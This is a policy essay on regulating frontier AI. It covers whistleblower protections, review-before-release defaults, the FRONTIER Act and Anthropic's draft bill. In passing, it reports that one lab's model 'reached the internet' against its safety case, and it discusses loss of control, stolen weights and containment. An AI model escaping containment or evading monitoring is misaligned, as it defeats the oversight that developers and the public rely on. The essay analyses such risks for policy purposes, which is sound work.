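Confidential reports to the state are generally preferable to public disclosure, which also informs rivals and attackers. But the state may not act on them. California's Attorney General has no clear duty to intervene over a danger that breaks no law. Publicity can bring about change when a confidential report does not. OpenAI, for example, changed its exit agreements after the press wrote about them. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked liability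 under a confidentiality agreement by exposing how the firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data, and whose account led to federal inquiries. California could protect employees who go public as a last resort, after telling the state and waiting a fixed time.

Some employees resign before they speak publicly. In September 2026 a researcher who had just left Anthropic said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A company cannot dismiss someone who has left, but general warnings like these give a regulator little to investigate, and former employees no longer see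 what happens inside the company.

### Dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had violated its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes.

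The published evidence does not show who is right. Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 may not protect them, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI's management. They would have a better claim if they had also raised a catastrophic danger or a violation with their superiors and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal. Koch notes that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Staff who talk to evaluators need protection for doing so, or they may answer only the narrowest questions.

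In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Her concerns would probably not have counted as a catastrophic risk, so SB 53's rules on proof, which favour employees, would not have applied unless she had also reported a violation.

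There is no official count yet of employee reports under SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. A low number could mean that companies behave well or that staff are afraid to report, so it would help to know how many reports came from each kind of employee and how many led to an inquiry.

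### Objections to relying on employees

An employee's report may be wrong or incomplete. An engineer might report that a model failed a safety test without knowing that another team had fixed the problem and repeated the test. An employee with a grudge might leave out the second test on purpose. Officials therefore have reason to check a report before acting on it, which they can do by asking the company for all its results from that test. A false accusation also does less damage when it is made confidentially to a regulator than when it is published in a newspaper.

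AI companies worry more about their secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the protections unfairly against companies. But excluding contractors and most employees is a poor way to protect secrets, because the people SB 53 does cover often know the most sensitive ones. Limiting who may receive a report protects secrets better, and SB 53 gives no one it covers permission to tell a rival.

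Whistleblower protections could also damage trust inside safety teams. Researchers need to share half-formed doubts, but they may stop writing them down if a colleague could send them to the state. OpenAI defended the October dismissals by saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". The three researchers feared that the dismissals themselves had discouraged staff from speaking freely. SB 53 gives safety staff stronger protection than their colleagues, which may add to the problem because a nervous manager could invite them to fewer meetings. Protecting all employees equally would remove this incentive.

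Finally, a regulator cannot count on anyone coming forward. Suppose ten people know about a hidden test result and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If the company lets only three people see the result, the chance falls to 14 per cent. It may be lower still if each expects someone else to report.

A reward could make people more willing to report. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. But the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, so a reward at the same rates would be at most $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

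## How to structure oversight when information is incomplete

Even with audits, confidential access and reports from employees, a regulator will often have to deal with a new model before it knows whether the model is dangerous. The law has to settle what happens in the meantime. Lawmakers can choose between three defaults:

- *Release and report*: the company releases the model when it likes and tells the authority about the risks. The authority must find grounds to intervene.
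- *Wait for review*: the company holds the model back for a fixed period, or until officials have examined it.
- *Prove safety first*: the company may release the model only after convincing the authority that it is safe enough.

If everyone could tell whether a model was safe, all three defaults would lead to the same decision. When nobody can tell, the default determines who is most affected by the uncertainty. Release and report mostly puts the public at risk, because a dangerous model may be released. The other two defaults mostly affect the company and its customers, because the release of a harmless model may be delayed.

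### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a model has a probability q of being dangerous, in which case its release would cause harm H. A review would discover the danger with probability d. It would take T weeks, and each week of delay would cost society B in lost benefits. The review is worth waiting for if

q × d × H > T × B

If there is a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster and officials would notice the danger half the time, the review prevents $500 million of harm on average. If the model brings benefits of $50 million a week, delaying it four weeks for the review costs $200 million, so the review is worthwhile. But if inexperienced officials would notice the danger only one time in ten, the review prevents an average of $100 million of harm, which is less than the $200 million it costs.

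Nobody can measure these quantities well, and the company usually has the best idea of how likely the danger is. The calculation still shows that the value of a waiting period depends on how well people use it, but it leaves out whether a mistake can be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Lawmakers therefore have more reason to require a review before a company publishes weights than before it sells access to a model.

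### Release and report

California, New York and Illinois have chosen release and report. Ziosi and colleagues, in a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call this approach "trust but verify". States trust companies to design their own risk management but require them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

The Carnegie report raises three choices that California must make early on, including which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. A low threshold for coverage would bring in developers whose models pose little danger, while a high one could miss a small company with an unusually capable model. Officials can check specific promises more easily than vague ones, but if the state dictates the details too soon, companies may keep running poor tests because the law requires them.

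Finally, officials must choose how to triage information about incidents so that they deal with the most urgent reports first. They could, for example, look immediately at any report of stolen weights or a model outside its developer's control, and study minor failures in batches. Triage only works if the state learns of serious incidents, and the report recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about them. It also recommends that the state strengthen the supply of outside evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

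So far, California has relied more on trust than on verification. It requires no audit and gives officials no specific right to read what a company redacts. Release and report can work without these safeguards if mistakes are small and the state can correct them later, but it is a poor default for a danger that officials could have found only in the redacted passages.

### Waiting for review

In 2026 the federal government moved towards reviewing models before release, though without a law requiring it. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

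On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) therefore describes these interventions as a licensing system in practice. A company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request after seeing the government force a competitor to withdraw its models.

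One advantage of the arrangement over the state laws is that federal officials can test a model themselves before the public uses it, instead of relying on a company's summary. The government can also change its methods quickly, without waiting for Congress.

A proper licensing law would specify what evidence companies must bring, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. In early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Secrecy is reasonable for test questions but much harder to justify for criteria and deadlines. Unless these are published, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because its developer had fallen out with the government.

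The terms may change again. DiMolfetta reports that a task force led by Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relationship with developers.

### Proving safety first

A company that has to prove its model is safe would normally submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable in a particular setting. For a model that can find software flaws, the company might claim that criminals could not use it to break into hospitals. It would argue that its safeguards block such requests and that its monitoring detects anyone who gets past them, and give test results for both. An official can then look for the weakest step in the argument.

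OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). However, one of its models reached the internet in September, even though the safety case for the training run had assumed this was impossible. A regulator that had read the safety case without testing the network would probably have accepted it.

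Proof is also difficult because rare failures matter. If a company attacks its safeguards 100 times and they hold every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, about 300 of every 10,000 attempts by criminals would succeed. To show that the rate was below 0.01 per cent, the company would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and those attempts would have to resemble real attacks. A regulator that insisted on such evidence for every danger might never approve anything.

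*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes a less demanding law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

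These proposals combine all three defaults. The company would have to assess the risk, but the government would still need grounds to block training. The 60 to 90 days are a waiting period before internal use, for which the state laws require only a summary that may arrive weeks later. As an experiment, Anthropic will itself wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

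Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would help whatever default the regulator adopts for acting on incomplete information, because they would reduce how much it doesn't know. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The same objection applies to a very strict duty to prove safety, which would amount to a pause if no company could meet it.

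The November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture". The charge is that an established company wants rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Lawmakers could largely avoid this problem by covering only the biggest developers, as the state laws do for their heavier duties.

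### A warning two weeks before release

Suppose that on 1 March a company publishes a redacted summary of its risk assessment for a new model, which it plans to release on 15 March. The company discloses that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and states that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. It has removed the model's success rate and the description of the safeguards.

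Under California's version of release and report, officials can ask for the missing passages, but the company may refuse. Two weeks is very little time to enforce a subpoena. The model goes on sale on 15 March. If someone gets past the safeguards a week later and uses the model to steal data, the company may not have to report it, because the definition of a critical safety incident generally requires injury or catastrophic damage.

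If the law imposed a 30-day review, the company could not release the model before 31 March. Officials could measure the success rate themselves, which would make that redaction matter less. They would still need to know how the safeguards worked and have access to a version of the model without them. The law could encourage the company to cooperate by starting the 30 days only when officials had the full text. If the company held it back until 10 March, the earliest release date would be 9 April.

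The law would also have to say what happens if officials haven't finished by then. Letting the company go ahead would mean that an overworked office approves models by default, while making it wait would mean that a backlog blocks releases. A compromise would be to allow officials one extension if they give written reasons. Under the voluntary federal arrangement, by contrast, the company could release the model on 15 March whatever officials had found, unless the government persuaded it to wait or used another power, such as export controls.

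If the company had to prove safety before release, its redactions would weaken its case, since it could not rely on evidence the authority had not seen. It would therefore have a strong reason to give the authority the success rate and the details of the safeguards in confidence. The release would wait until the authority was satisfied, which might take a week or a year.

| | Release and report | Wait for review | Prove safety first |
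|---|---|---|---|
| What happens on 15 March | The model goes on sale | The company waits until at least 31 March | The company waits for approval |
| Effect of the redactions | Officials know less | Officials can run their own tests, and the clock may not start | The company cannot use the evidence it withholds |
| If officials do nothing | The release stands | Depends on the law | No release |
| Most likely mistake | A dangerous model reaches the public | A rushed review misses the danger | A safe and useful model stays off the market |

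The model in this example could also help defenders find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them, so keeping it from everyone means losing security benefits as well as money. An authority could let the company supply it to selected defenders first. This would be easier under a review or approval system, because officials could attach the condition before anyone else had access.

### The FRONTIER Act

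The FRONTIER Act, the bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would license outside verifiers, combines release and report with an emergency brake. The text before the US House of Representatives would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would publish frameworks, register, report incidents and send quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, much as they do under the state laws. But the bill corrects several of the weaknesses in those laws:

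- The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies could not choose all the terms themselves.
- A company that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full text.
- Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model would count as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt.
- The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day for as long as a violation continued. In the earlier example of a breach worth $20 million, a company certain to be caught would lose money after three weeks.

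Release would still be the default, since a company could publish its report on the day it released the model. The Secretary of Commerce would need to issue an emergency order to stop a release, and such an order could also restrict a model's development or internal use.

The bill handles incomplete information by requiring more evidence as time passes. The Secretary could issue a provisional order with only a preliminary determination that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The order would last at most 45 days. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

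In the example, Commerce would have the unredacted summary from the start. The Secretary could serve a provisional order on 14 March, the day before the planned release. The company would have until 24 March to apply for a hearing, and if it applied that day, the Secretary would have to decide by 23 April. The provisional order would expire on 28 April, which would leave five days to issue a final one. Ignoring an order could cost the company $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully ignored one could go to prison for up to ten years.

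The power has a high threshold because the bill defines catastrophe much as the states do. A model that would probably cause $200 million of damage would not qualify. The bill also gives companies little protection against a mistaken provisional order. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against one until the Secretary had issued a final order, so a model could be off the market for more than twice as long as Anthropic's models were in June. However, the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order without materially different facts.

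In return, companies would gain some protection from arbitrary treatment. The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might prevent a repeat of the June episode, but an administration could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign state.

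The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that it focuses on a handful of companies and spares smaller ones (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, called the bill "not perfect" but said it could pass. After the attack on Hugging Face, he pressed for added language on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A safety group had already complained that the June draft that led to the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

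### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence to judge whether safeguards are adequate | Certify themselves |
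| Government standards | Commerce sets minimum requirements | Commerce may not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce issues an order, which a court may review later | Commerce must persuade a federal court first |
| State laws on frontier AI | Blocks them in three areas | Blocks them, and also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

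Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

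In the two-week warning example, Commerce would have to prepare a detailed case and win an order before 15 March, so it would carry the burden of proof when it knew least. Anthropic's draft is therefore a stronger form of release and report than the FRONTIER Act.

Involving a court early has some merit, since a judge can stop officials from using a safety power to punish a company they dislike, and the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models only four months before the leak. But lawmakers could get this protection without making Commerce wait, by letting an order take effect at once and requiring a judge to review it within a few days. This would also improve on the FRONTIER Act.

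Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on the automation of AI research. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had turned ideas it had promoted for months into a draft bill because policymakers wanted to see legislative language. He added that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill shows what it is willing to accept. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

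### The Senate disclosure proposal

Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford, announced a narrower bill on 24 September. It would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

In a letter that the Office of Sen. Britt published, the same senators had compared model cards and system cards to nutrition labels, and argued that the cards help outside evaluators, governments and consumers make better decisions. The comparison works for facts that a buyer can use, such as what a company has tested a model for. It works less well for the success rate of a cyberattack, which few buyers could interpret and which might help an attacker choose a model.

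The FTC already has experienced lawyers and can demand documents, as it did in its study of AI partnerships, while a new Commerce office would need months to hire people. But the FTC mainly works on competition and consumer protection, so it would need to hire or borrow people who can judge the quality of tests for catastrophic risk.

A separate House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, offers one way for the FTC to handle confidential material. The bill would have the FTC consult technical agencies and set one standard for what developers tell the FTC and another for what they tell the public (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

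The main objection to the Senate proposal, as to disclosure in general, is that transparency will keep falling short without binding standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, made this argument in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They want federal standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits. In the two-week example, a disclosure law might let the FTC punish the company for a misleading summary, but that alone would not keep a dangerous model off the market.

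### Prospects in Congress

None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July and that it was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Senate proposal was public, and Anthropic's text was still a company draft.

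They also compete with other proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

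Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want to pass an AI bill but may face opposition from the White House.

### State and federal control

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing their own rules on outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate how people and businesses use AI. The June draft limited this preemption to three years, but the bill that Obernolte introduced sets no time limit.

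Supporters of replacing state laws with a federal law want to avoid a patchwork of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law will benefit consumers and industry only if it replaces state laws, because patchworks for other digital technologies have been costly and confusing. This argument will get stronger if states adopt conflicting rules, such as audits on different schedules. At present, the three state laws are so similar that the cost of complying with all of them is modest.

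The groups behind the September letter want federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. States can act faster than Congress, which took years to get this far, while California, New York and Illinois passed laws within about ten months of one another. States can also test ideas for everyone else. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's experience to give federal lawmakers evidence, but the state's law must stay in force long enough to produce it.

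In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). But four months later, its own draft would have blocked state laws in exchange for rules that its critics did not consider rigorous. Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough".

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has three flaws that lawmakers could repair without giving up a national standard:

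- It has no delayed start, so states might have to stop enforcing their laws as soon as the bill passed. The federal duty to publish a framework would begin a year later.
- It protects every company that builds AI models from state rules on these subjects, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. A state could not require a smaller developer to report a catastrophic risk, even though no federal rule would cover that developer either.
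- The Under Secretary could raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, this gap will grow.

It is also unclear how much existing state law the clause would block. The clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that duties already in force are not new. Hashim still expects the bill to preempt the existing laws. Congress could settle this by naming the laws it means to replace.

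States would keep a role in enforcement. State attorneys general could choose to receive companies' confidential reports and could sue under the federal law, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority. California's case against OpenAI relies on general laws against unfair competition and nuisance, so the FRONTIER Act would probably not affect it. Anthropic's draft might affect it if the state asked a court to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

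### Staff and money

Any default except the loosest form of release and report depends on officials who can judge a model quickly. Suppose a proper review takes six specialists 20 working days, or 120 days of work. To finish in the ten working days before 15 March, the office would need 12 specialists. If six companies each released five models a year, the reviews would take 3,600 days of work, enough for about 16 full-time staff. But releases tend to cluster because companies respond to one another, and reviewing two models in the same fortnight would take 24 specialists.

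An office can prepare for this by asking companies for advance notice of releases, keeping outside evaluators on contract and learning a company's systems before an emergency. It also needs reliable funding. New York makes large frontier developers pay for its new office. The FRONTIER Act would charge them only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to pay for reading incident reports, checking redactions and preparing emergency orders.

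Regulators compete for staff with the companies they oversee. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Another writer has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but they make waiting periods and declarations of interest more important.

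### Making honesty pay

The default also affects what companies choose to reveal. If a company can sell a model regardless of what it reports, honesty does it little harm beyond bad publicity and hints to its rivals. But if reporting a danger leads to a three-month delay, the company has a reason to describe an alarming result as inconclusive, or not to run the test. Lawmakers can weaken this incentive by basing the review requirement on facts that are harder to misrepresent, such as the computing power used in training. A company would then face the same review whether or not it reported a danger, and could shorten it by being open.

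A duty to prove safety solves one problem of disclosure, because the law itself treats silence as bad news. But companies can still select their evidence. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one safety test, and the company runs five independent tests. The chance that the model passes at least one is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

If an AI company could submit only its best safety test result, it would usually have something reassuring to show regulators. Drug regulators face the same problem, and many countries require companies to register clinical trials before the trials begin. An AI regulator could require developers to register their main safety tests in advance and report every result.

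The FRONTIER Act sets the same maximum penalty for a company that reports a problem as for one that hides it, although a court might be more lenient if the company came forward. In the two-week example, a law could cut the penalty for any related breach if the company supplied the redacted passages within, say, two days of a request, and raise it for each day after that.
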